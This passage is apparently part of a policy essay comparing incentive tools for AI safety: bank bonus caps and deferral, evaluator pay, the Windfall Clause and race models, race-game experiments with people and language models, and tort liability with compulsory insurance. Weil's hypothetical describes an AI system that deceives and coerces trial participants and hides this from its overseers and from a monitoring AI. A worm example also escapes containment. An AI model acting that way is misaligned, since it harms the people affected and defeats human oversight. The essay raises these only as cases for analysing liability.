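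The results on beta are hard to reconcile. Affected banks' beta rose when the cap was introduced in 2014, and UK banks' beta rose when it was abolished. If higher fixed pay caused the first increase by insuring managers against failure, the fall in top managers' fixed pay after 2023 should have lowered beta. More likely, at least one of the increases had another cause, such as the debt crisis for the first or the 2022 turmoil in British markets for the second. Neither study is strong evidence that a bonus cap makes banks safer or more dangerous.

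The EU has kept its cap for now. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Unveils Reform Agenda For EU Bank Competitiveness*, the European Commission has proposed lighter pay rules for material risk takers, with draft laws due in early 2027. It's not clear whether the cap itself will change.

### Delaying and reclaiming pay

Regulators can also control when a banker gets to keep a bonus, without limiting its size. Deferral rules require the bank to hold back part of the bonus for some years. The bank can cancel the unpaid part if losses or misconduct come to light during that time, a practice bankers call malus. Clawback rules require the banker to return money already received.

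When the UK dropped the cap, it kept rules of this kind. Banks had to defer at least 40% of variable pay for at least four years, and at least 60% for bankers whose variable pay was £500,000 or more. At least half of variable pay had to be in shares or similar instruments. A banker who earns a £1 million bonus every year, with £600,000 of each deferred for four years, soon has £2.4 million that the bank could withhold. That is more than the banker could gain from a gamble in any single year, so the threat of losing it can deter the gamble even when the chance of a loss is fairly small. Deferral works only if the loss appears within the deferral period and the bank can connect it to the banker responsible.

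The evidence on deferral is only slightly better than the evidence on the cap. Kleymenova and Tuna studied the UK's deferral rules of 2010. As De Angelis and his co-authors summarise their results, UK banks' contribution to systemic risk fell relative to other UK companies, but not relative to banks in the EU or the United States. Those banks faced new rules of their own at about the same time, so the effect of the UK's rules is hard to isolate. Deferral may also have made it harder for banks to keep their chief executives. Staff want compensation for the wait, and Sakalauskaite and Harris found some evidence that deferral raised total pay.

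The cap and deferral partly work against each other. The invented contract above illustrates the UK regulators' third reason: a bank that defers 60% of the bonus holds back €1.2 million in an ordinary year before the cap and €0.9 million after it. But Colonnello and his co-authors cite a model by Thanassoulis and Tanaka in which clawback restrains risk at a bank too big to fail only when combined with something like a bonus cap. Without one, shareholders who expect a bailout can offer bonuses large enough to outweigh the threat of clawback. The UK's argument is therefore strongest for banks whose shareholders want prudence.

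### Pay at AI companies

Frontier developers give their staff much of their pay in shares or rights to shares. Staff who test whether a new model is safe to release are also paid this way. If these testers report a serious danger and the company holds the model back, their own shares may lose value. One proposal is therefore to pay them in cash.

In banking, the shift from variable to fixed pay undermined the rule. A rule for AI risk evaluators would aim for that shift, because an evaluator on a fixed salary earns nothing extra from a release. The drawbacks would be modest if the rule covered only evaluators, who are a small part of the workforce. But the company would have to define who counts as an evaluator, and people might hesitate to move into the job.

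The main objection to cash pay is that equity makes an evaluator's warning more credible. When evaluators recommend a delay that will cost them a lot of money, colleagues have good reason to think they mean it. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone who shares the company's fortunes than to a salaried outsider. Supporters of cash pay correctly reply that a company with a sound process would act on the risk estimate regardless of how much money the evaluator stood to lose, but companies may not have such a process.

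The disagreement is about how often managers would ignore a warning from someone paid in cash. Suppose evaluators have doubts about 20 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Evaluators paid in cash report all 20. Evaluators with equity report only the eight they feel surest about, six of which are dangerous. If managers act on every warning from the evaluators with equity, they stop six dangerous models and delay two safe ones. With evaluators paid in cash, managers stop more than six dangerous models only if they act on more than 60% of the warnings, and they then also delay more than six safe ones.

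These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a problem the credibility argument leaves out. Equity makes each warning more informative by discouraging some warnings, and a company cannot respond to a danger that nobody reports. Cash pay seems better where a missed warning could be catastrophic, especially if a rule set in advance determines which test results stop a release. The managers who make the final decision would still have their shares.

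An EU-style cap would fit AI companies badly because a share grant, unlike a cash bonus, can change in value after it is awarded. An engineer with a salary of $400,000 and a grant of $400,000 in shares would satisfy a 100% limit, but if the shares rose tenfold, the grant would be worth $4 million. A regulator that measured the ratio when the engineer received the shares would miss most of the gain, and one that measured it later would punish companies for a rise they could not predict. The cap also would not cover shares that founders and early employees already own.

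Shares have some of the features that bank regulators wanted from deferred pay, since staff often wait years to receive them and the shares lose value if the company fails. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz, whose study Colonnello and his co-authors cite, found that banks whose chief executives had incentives more closely tied to shareholders' wealth did worse in the financial crisis. Those executives kept their shares and lost heavily, so they had probably misjudged the risk rather than gambled with other people's money. AI adds a further difficulty because a model could do great harm to outsiders without comparable damage to the developer's share price.

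Malus, the cancellation of pay that has been awarded but not yet received, would be easier to apply to AI developers than the cap. A developer could cancel the pending shares of staff who hid a test result or released a model against the company's own rules. It would need a record of who knew what and who decided, but it would not have to wait for a catastrophe. A listed company that had to pay its evaluators in cash would also have to ban them from owning its shares, since they could otherwise buy shares with their salary.

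The UK's experience after 2023 is a poor guide to what would happen if AI companies paid their staff without restriction. De Angelis and his co-authors suggest that extreme risks may not have risen because capital and liquidity rules already limited what bankers could do, however they were paid. Frontier developers face no equivalent rules, so their staff's incentives probably matter more.

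## The Windfall Clause and games of racing developers

OpenAI's cap limited what one company's investors could earn, and the EU's bonus cap covered individual bankers. Neither changed what a developer gains by beating its rivals to a breakthrough. If the first firm to build a transformative system takes most of the profit, every firm has a reason to hurry. A shared promise to give away part of that profit might weaken that reason for all of them. No group of AI developers has made such a promise, so the evidence comes from mathematical models and laboratory games.

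### How the Clause would work

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI firms bind themselves to donate a rising share of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that no firm could earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. Firms would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits.

The share depends on how large the firm's profit is relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. In the paper's example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

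| Profit as a share of world product | Rate | Profit in the bracket | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm gives away just under 10% of its profit. If it earned $10 trillion, it would give away about 15%, and even a firm whose profit equalled gross world product would give away only 47%. This schedule always leaves the firm at least half of each extra dollar, whereas OpenAI's cap left the investor nothing above the ceiling. O'Keefe and his co-authors wanted the firm to keep a share because a firm that gains nothing from further profit has a strong reason to evade the promise.

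The promise has a low expected cost when a firm makes it. For a firm with a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060, which would then owe $488 billion a year forever, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate an expected cost of $649 million at a discount rate of roughly 10% a year. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (A rate of exactly 10% gives about $1 billion, which is still affordable for a large technology company.) They expect American courts to accept the promise because courts judge a company's decisions by what was reasonable at the time. They compare it to share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later brought him $5.3 billion before tax but were worth far less when the company granted them.

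The proposal was mainly about distributing money, to help people who lost their jobs to automation and to spread the gains beyond shareholders. It is less clear that the Clause would make developers more careful, since a profit tax alone did not change the firm's choice in the earlier numerical example. That example had no rival firm, and the argument that the Clause improves safety depends on there being one.

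### The race model

This argument rests on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

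The winner's system works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect these odds. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

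Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e = 0.5. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing safety below s − 0.2. Winning that way is worth almost s − 0.2 to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5s. The second team therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is above 0.4. To stay in front, the leader cuts its safety to 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

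The model includes only the racing teams. They cut corners even though they would lose everything in a disaster, so their risk-taking does not come from ignoring harm to others. Making the winner pay damages would not help if the disaster had already left it with nothing.

The risk of disaster depends on how many teams there are, how much they mind losing and what they know. These figures follow from the model's formulas with μ = 2:

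| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is generally more dangerous when teams know more about their positions. A team that knows nothing about its position might already be winning, so cutting safety could add risk for no gain, while a team that knows it is barely ahead has to respond to the rival behind it. This counts against the common advice that developers should be open about their capabilities, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also prevent the trust needed for an agreement.

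A higher μ lowers the risk because skill then matters more than shortcuts. The other patterns have exceptions. When μ and enmity are both low, a race in which teams know everyone's capability can be safer than one in which they know only their own. When μ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats many others.

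### What sharing the prize changes

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the Clause to this model. The winner donates a share τ of the prize to causes that all the firms value to some extent. "Donation enmity" measures how much a firm minds the money going to those causes, on the same scale as enmity towards a rival. If donation enmity is 0.2, a donation of the whole prize is worth 0.8 to every firm, whoever wins.

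In the earlier example, a safe win was worth 1 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser. If the winner donates half the prize, it gets 0.5 from the half it keeps and 0.4 from the donation, for a total of 0.9. The loser gets 0.25 from the half the winner keeps and 0.4 from the donation, for a total of 0.65. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, so the second team is less willing to take risks, and the leader can take more precautions.

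| Share of the prize donated | Value of a safe win to the winner | Value to the loser | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 9.8%, the share in the $5 trillion example | 0.98 | 0.53 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 72% |
| 65% | 0.87 | 0.70 | 100% |

Both firms gain. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87 if it promises 65%, because it gives up some of the prize but no longer risks losing all of it.

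However, the schedule that O'Keefe and his co-authors published raises the leader's safety only from 40% to 43%. Bova and his co-authors recommend a much stronger Clause. If firms sign before anyone knows who is ahead, only a promise of the entire prize guarantees full safety, since the lead may turn out to be tiny. Such a promise conflicts with the original requirement that a firm should always gain by earning more.

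In the paper's base case, with two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, firms do better by signing away everything as long as donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. This limit is higher when there are more rivals, more enmity, less room for skill or, in most cases, more information, because each of these makes the race without a Clause more dangerous. Once the firms know one another's capabilities, a smaller promise can be enough, as in the table. Signing at that point can benefit everyone whenever donation enmity is below 0.5 and the leader is not already fully safe.

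Bova and colleagues conclude from this that firms would rarely want to leave an early Clause once they learned who was ahead. But their formulas imply that a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway gains nothing from the Clause and gives up part of the prize. In the base case, with capabilities drawn at random, 56% of races have such a leader. The Clause is most attractive to firms that are close together, and a firm that signed early and then found it had a big lead would regret signing but still be bound.

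The result also requires every firm to care about the same causes and to fear the disaster equally. A firm that expected to survive the disaster largely unharmed would have less to gain from a safer race.

### Objections to the Clause

Investors may put their money into firms that have not signed the Clause. Readers raised this in the comments on *FHI Report*, the proposal's announcement on an online forum. One, a former equity analyst, argued that no clever financing can solve the problem, because a share is worth the future cash it brings and the Clause takes a fixed part of that cash. Exempting shares sold after signing would keep new investors interested but open a loophole. The founders of a start-up could sign, sell new shares until the original shares made up 1% of the company, and then buy back the original shares.

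One of the people who proposed the Windfall Clause replied that a firm could instead issue special shares when it signs and place them in a trust. These shares would rank behind all others and have little value at first. That might protect the promise from dilution, but a rival that had promised nothing would still be the better investment.

Bova and his co-authors suggest instead that no firm should owe anything unless every competitor has signed. When the Clause is in force, investors then have no unsigned rival to turn to. But a single hold-out releases everyone, so investors who dislike the Clause need only persuade one firm not to sign, or start a new firm that doesn't. A tax imposed by law would not depend on each firm's consent, at least within one country.

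Another comment was that firms would abandon some investments, because a project that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% profits tax and a 50% donation. The author accepted that the Clause would discourage some innovation and compared it to a fuel tax that pays for roads, since huge AI profits are an imperfect measure of AI risk, just as fuel use is an imperfect measure of road wear. The author agreed that a charge on the risk itself would be better. The 5% example exaggerates the cost, though, because the 50% rate applies only to profits above a tenth of gross world product.

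A firm can also break its promise. O'Keefe and his co-authors think that careful drafting could close many loopholes but admit that the Clause probably cannot stop a firm that deliberately ignores it. The winner of such a race might even be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. In the example, a winner that has promised half the prize gets 0.9 if it pays and 1 if it doesn't, and by then the danger is over. If rivals expect it not to pay, they will race as though nobody had signed. Bova and his co-authors answer that firms gain so much from a safer race that they have a powerful incentive to find a way to commit themselves, but that incentive does not give them a way to do it.

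*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (Larks, 2023) argues that a badly designed Clause would make the race more dangerous. Under ordinary corporate governance, a chief executive personally controls perhaps a few per cent of the profits. If managers choose where the donations go, the chief executive could direct as much as half. The chief executive could spend that money on political causes, though not on personal luxuries, and many very rich people care more about the causes. Winning would then be worth more to the chief executive, who decides how fast to go, and losing to a political opponent would be worse.

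The model supports this worry. Suppose the winner donates half the prize to causes it chooses and values as highly as cash, so a safe win is still worth 1 to it. The loser, which dislikes those causes, would get 0.5 if the winner kept the whole prize but only 0.3 if the whole prize went to them, so donating half lowers its payoff to 0.4. The leader's safety then falls from 40% to 33%. The same donation to causes both firms valued raised the leader's safety to 72%.

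Larks therefore wants firms to name the beneficiaries in advance, and ideally to all name the same ones, such as everyone in the world in equal cash payments. In the comments, Ben West pointed out that the original proposal already included the idea of a trust outside the developer's control. Larks replied that no firm was known to have set up such a binding trust and that managers would have wide discretion over its design. Another reader suggested oversight by the company's board, but Larks expected boards to stop only gross abuses, since many technology founders hold extra votes or fill the board with friends. Larks's objection applies to a loosely written Clause but is much weaker against one that sends fixed payments to named recipients.

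### Rewarding safe developers or punishing unsafe ones

The Clause changes the prize at the end of the race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies incentives that act during the race by changing how fast the competitors can go. Its model is evolutionary: developers meet in pairs and tend to copy the more successful strategy, rather than calculating their best move.

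In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and advances at speed 1, and an unsafe one pays nothing and advances faster, say at speed 1.5. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize, and two who finish together share it. An unsafe winner loses everything with some probability, which is the risk of disaster. At speed 1.5, the outcome without incentives depends on which of three ranges this risk falls in:

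| Risk of disaster for an unsafe developer | Better for the developers as a group | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

The lower threshold comes from comparing a population of safe developers with a population of unsafe ones. The unsafe population earns prizes 1.5 times as fast, so it does better if disasters destroy less than a third of its wins. The upper threshold is much higher because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from any safe rival it meets. Against an even mix of rivals, it earns 4.5 times as much as a safe developer before accounting for disasters, so safe developers do better only if disasters destroy more than 78% of unsafe wins.

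Incentives are needed only in the middle range. The model adds developers who always play safe and punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. In a separate version, they reward a safe rival by speeding it up, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. In both versions, the developer who intervenes loses some speed. In the middle range, punishment usually reduced unsafe behaviour at least as well as reward did, and it could work even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. Reward did better only where it slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient much more.

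Below a risk of 33%, punishment that harmed its target a lot and the punisher only a little still pushed developers towards safety, although developers as a group would have done better by moving fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards did not have this effect. Developers who gave rewards lost out to safe developers who accepted rewards but gave none, who in turn lost out to unsafe ones, so fast development survived where it was worthwhile. Han and colleagues advise using punishment when the risk is clearly high and preferring rewards when it is unknown.

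That advice depends on who bears the harm. In this model, a disaster destroys only the unsafe developer's own gains, so the 33% threshold leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. If each disaster also harmed outsiders by as much as the developer lost, the threshold would halve to about 17%. Some of the punishment treated as excessive in the model would then be justified, and for a disaster that mostly hurts the public, nearly all of it would be. The model also assumes that competitors impose the penalties. A regulator doesn't fall behind in the race when it fines someone, but it may find it harder than a rival does to detect unsafe development.

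### People and language models in a race game

Two experiments from 2026, both co-authored by Han, had people play a similar race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the task. They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5. The unsafe move also earned more points immediately. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 points and a safe move earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, it earned 2 and a safe move earned 0.6.

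The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out all their points. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe move, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

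The researchers registered two predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. People facing a 90% maximum risk played no more safely than people facing 60%, and people who took more risk in a separate gambling task did not make more unsafe moves. The researchers later added a group facing a 10% maximum risk. They report a significant difference between this group and the others but describe its direction inconsistently. Their regressions and discussion suggest more unsafe play at 10%.

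The prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, nine safe moves earn 59 points, including half the prize. Replacing one of them with an unsafe move puts the player half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. The expected score is then about 99 points even when the maximum risk is 90%, because one unsafe move in nine carries only a 10% chance of a setback. A single unsafe move therefore raises the expected score substantially at every risk level in the experiment.

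The finding in the paper's title came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after the predictions had failed. Its firmest result is that people responded to their rivals. In the fullest regression, players who had just moved safely had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to an unsafe move if their rival had just moved unsafely. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After both players had moved safely, a player's odds of making an unsafe move were about a third higher with each further step behind, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in another version of the regression. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations shows cause and effect.

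The experiment provides little evidence about how firms behave. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. The players risked only their own points, while the main worry about AI is harm to other people. Unlike the players, a company has engineers who may object, customers who may leave, regulators, and years to change course. No group played with a shared prize, a fine or a reward for safety, so the experiment did not test the Clause or the incentives in the evolutionary model.

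Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven language models and compared 60 records of play from each with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Individual people varied widely, while most of the models repeated a few patterns. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing the unsafe move almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

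The researchers also tested whether a model could follow the game, but they report results only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The stronger models may not share these failures, but their understanding has not been measured.

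The models' instructions had a much larger effect than anything in the human data. Pham and colleagues varied how willing to take risks the prompt said the executive was, using six levels. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's choices in this game are poor evidence of how a company would behave, because a sentence in the prompt can largely determine them.

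## Liability and compulsory insurance: AI lawsuits and Texas oil wells

Unlike the Windfall Clause, which would reduce what a developer gains by winning a race, tort law changes what a developer could lose, because injured people can sue for compensation. Tort law already applies to AI companies, and the first group of lawsuits has reached the courts. Compulsory insurance has no track record in AI yet, but in 2002 Texas imposed a similar requirement on thousands of oil and gas producers, and an economist has measured the results.

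### Negligence and strict liability as incentives

In the United States, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a careless developer can therefore be liable without any new AI statute. In one of its examples, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm to test its abilities, and the worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages machines worldwide. In another, a company releases a model without checking how criminals might use it. Courts decide whether a firm took reasonable care by looking at precedent, expert opinion and industry practice, and a firm that has broken a safety statute or ignored a common standard will find it hard to defend itself.

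Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. It covers a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. Frontier AI could conceivably qualify, since only a few firms develop it and the risks may be unusually large. But courts rarely add activities to the list, and they usually don't hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this basis once a dangerous object has left its possession.

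Strict liability gives a developer more reason than negligence to look for better precautions. Suppose the hypothetical developer from the first section, whose test costs 30 and cuts expected harm from 50 to 10, finds a further safeguard that costs 3 and cuts expected harm from 10 to 4. Under strict liability, the developer adopts the safeguard because it saves 6 in expected damages. Under negligence, if courts accept the test as reasonable care, the developer already owes nothing, so the safeguard only costs it money. A testing mandate likewise gives the developer no reason to add safeguards beyond the required test.

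Strict liability rewards a developer for adding a safeguard even if no official knew it was possible, and a court doesn't have to work out what the developer should have done. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, emphasizes this because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so a regulator has no complete list of precautions to require. Van der Merwe and his co-authors agree that strict liability gives the clearest incentive to go beyond the rules, but they think negligence liability also gives some, since a firm that obeys every regulation can still lose in court if it has fallen behind the standards its rivals follow.

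However, strict liability does not account for the benefits a developer brings to outsiders. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, partly because a court deciding whether a release was reasonable can count those benefits. Weil would rather reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, than have others bear part of the harm developers cause.

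Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, he wants courts to let the victim's case go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. For the worst behaviour, that would bring negligence fairly close to strict liability.

### Damages for a catastrophe that nearly happened

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a developer from risking a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it or stop the courts from working. He proposes that courts charge developers for that risk before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages when a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

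He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average.

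| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims | 100 × $100,000 | $10 million |
| Expected harm from the catastrophe | 0.2% × $1 trillion | $2 billion |
| Punitive damages for each victim | $2 billion ÷ 100 | $20 million |
| Total payment | $10 million + $2 billion | $2.01 billion |

This award makes the developer bear the full expected cost of the catastrophe only if the risky deployment is certain to end in such a lawsuit. If r is the chance of the catastrophe, H its harm, and q the chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful claim, the award has to be rH/q for the developer to expect to pay rH. That comes to $8 billion if q is one in four, and $200 billion if q is one in a hundred. The larger sum would use up most of the cash Anthropic held after its share offering and would bankrupt a smaller developer. So the rarer these smaller accidents are,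 the more likely the award is to exceed what the developer can pay, which is the problem the proposal was supposed to solve. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if such accidents are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect that.

American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove after an AI accident, and they are wary of punitive awards many times larger than the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation. He argues that state courts could change both doctrines but that legislation would be faster.

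The award also depends heavily on an estimate that nobody knows how to make well. If the jury puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, the punitive damages are $200 million, and at 2% they are $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. That is true, but a regulator can often use a rougher estimate, because a cheap test may be worth requiring whether the chance is 0.02% or 2%. But developers respond to the award they expect on average, so juries that guess too high in one case and too low in the next would undermine Weil's scheme less than juries that always guess too low.

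*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) gives another reason for caution. It models partly autonomous products, such as self-driving vehicles, that can cause ordinary accidents but may also carry an extreme risk of harm too large for the firm to be held fully liable. Making the firm pay more than the actual loss for ordinary accidents leads it to give the AI less autonomy, which can leave society better off even if the firm also spends less on research. A well-designed liability rule achieves the best possible outcome when research reduces the AI's risks in general, but no liability rule does when research can target the extreme risk specifically. The version published in *The Economic Journal* concludes that regulations limiting the extreme risk can then do better.

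This is probably because extra damages for ordinary accidents reward firms for making those accidents rarer. Research that halves the chance of a catastrophe but leaves the number of small accidents unchanged saves the firm no money. Weil's awards could avoid this problem because they would shrink when a jury found a smaller risk of catastrophe, but the jury would have to be able to tell whether a developer had done such research. Weil acknowledges that his scheme could fail because the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents may do little to prevent large ones.

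### Should tort law come before regulation?

If they had to choose, Van der Merwe and his co-authors would prefer administrative regulation to tort law, and would use lawsuits to fill gaps. Weil's reply to their article puts tort law first and regulation second.

The first difficulty is proving that AI caused the harm. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that a model was involved. Weil expects most AI harm to be easier to trace than climate damage, which nobody can attribute to a particular ton of carbon dioxide, but he admits that some causal chains are too long for any court to establish liability. If Meta published a model, Chinese laboratories learned from it, and OpenAI then hurried to stay ahead and caused an accident, nobody could hold Meta liable. He suggests that open release may therefore need direct regulation. Neither side thinks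 tort law can do much about election interference or political disinformation.

Another objection is that tort law is slow. A claim can take years or even decades to reach final judgment, and most viable claims settle first, so courts produce few precedents. Weil answers that a legislature can set the rules in advance and that firms respond to the liability they expect, not to past awards. But even if a statute settled whether liability is strict, developers would still not know how a jury would estimate the risk of a catastrophe, and most of the damages under Weil's proposal depend on that estimate.

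Liability also does little to restrain a developer that underestimates its own risks. Van der Merwe and his colleagues fear a "winner's curse", in which the firms most eager to release models are those that judge them safest, rightly or wrongly. To address this, and the problem of firms that could not pay damages, Weil proposes compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if it found an insurer or raised enough capital to insure itself. He calls this "a bit of a hybrid", which is fair, because insurers would have something close to the power to approve releases.

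The most troubling objection is that liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers. A company that investigates a risk and writes down what it finds creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan considers this perverse because society depends on developers to discover what their models can do. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce these risks. Van der Merwe and his co-authors suggest requiring companies to investigate, treating the investigation as evidence of care, or using strict liability for some risks.

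Strict liability would solve only part of this problem. Victims would no longer need internal documents to prove carelessness, but under Weil's scheme a memo putting the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% would be the best evidence for $2 billion in punitive damages. A legal duty to test models and keep the results therefore looks necessary under either kind of liability.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how useful known precautions are. Van der Merwe and colleagues want every developer of sufficiently powerful models to take certain important precautions, whatever it thinks of its own risk. Weil says that developers who expect to pay for harm would very likely take the obviously worthwhile precautions anyway, and that regulators would set some of the other rules too strictly and some too loosely. His first point assumes that developers expect to pay, and the objections about proof,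 delay and insolvency are reasons to doubt that they do.

### Lawsuits and the new European rules

The first important suits over general-purpose AI concern harm to individual users. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which makes a role-playing chatbot, after her 14-year-old son, who used the chatbot heavily, died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead in 2025. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*. Ramakrishnan's list of other suits includes *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August and November 2025.

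The case settled before trial, so there was no verdict on whether the chatbot's design caused the death. That fits the complaint that settlements keep tort law from developing. The main obstacle in cases like these is proving causation, not the defendant's insolvency, because a court has to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a person's life.

American courts have also not settled whether AI is a product, which matters because many states hold manufacturers to stricter rules than other defendants. Van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The group argues that developers now use contracts to pass liability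 to the businesses that deploy their models, although those businesses can do little to test the models or make them safer.

Legal scholars disagree about how far to go beyond negligence. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, supports strict liability, which makes the company pay regardless of fault, under three conditions. Of the parties the law can deter, the company must be the one that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Consumers must have little reason to protect themselves, as when their health insurers charge the same premium whatever AI products they use. The remaining risk must also be insurable. A chatbot that occasionally gives dangerous medical advice might meet all three conditions, but a catastrophe that injures everyone at once would not be insurable. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could raise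 the cost of insuring against injury so much that it hurts the people it is supposed to protect.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer that was not careless must still pay for harm caused by a defect. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

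This is not full strict liability, because a court still has to decide how safe the product should have been. In *New product liability in the Age of AI*, de Boiscuillé (2026) calls the result an updated version of an old regime, only partly adapted to the evidence problems that digital products create. The law firm Ashurst notes that the EU has dropped a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive.

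It is too early to say how much these suits and rules will change the products. The effect will also be hard to measure, because a new rule or prominent lawsuit tends to affect every AI company at once, leaving no similar firms for comparison. Texas accidentally created a comparison group when it required its oil producers to carry insurance.

### What happened when Texas made oil producers insure

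An oil or gas well that has stopped producing can contaminate groundwater unless someone plugs it. Small producers could avoid the cost of plugging by going bankrupt and leaving an "orphan" well that no solvent firm was responsible for. Texas had thousands of such producers. A firm with about $1 million in annual revenue ranked in the top fifth, and the smallest fifth earned less than about $27,000 each.

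In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all drillers to post a bond or buy insurance to cover damage beyond their own assets. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums according to each driller's safety record and ability to pay environmental costs. A firm with little money and many past violations would therefore pay more or fail to find cover.

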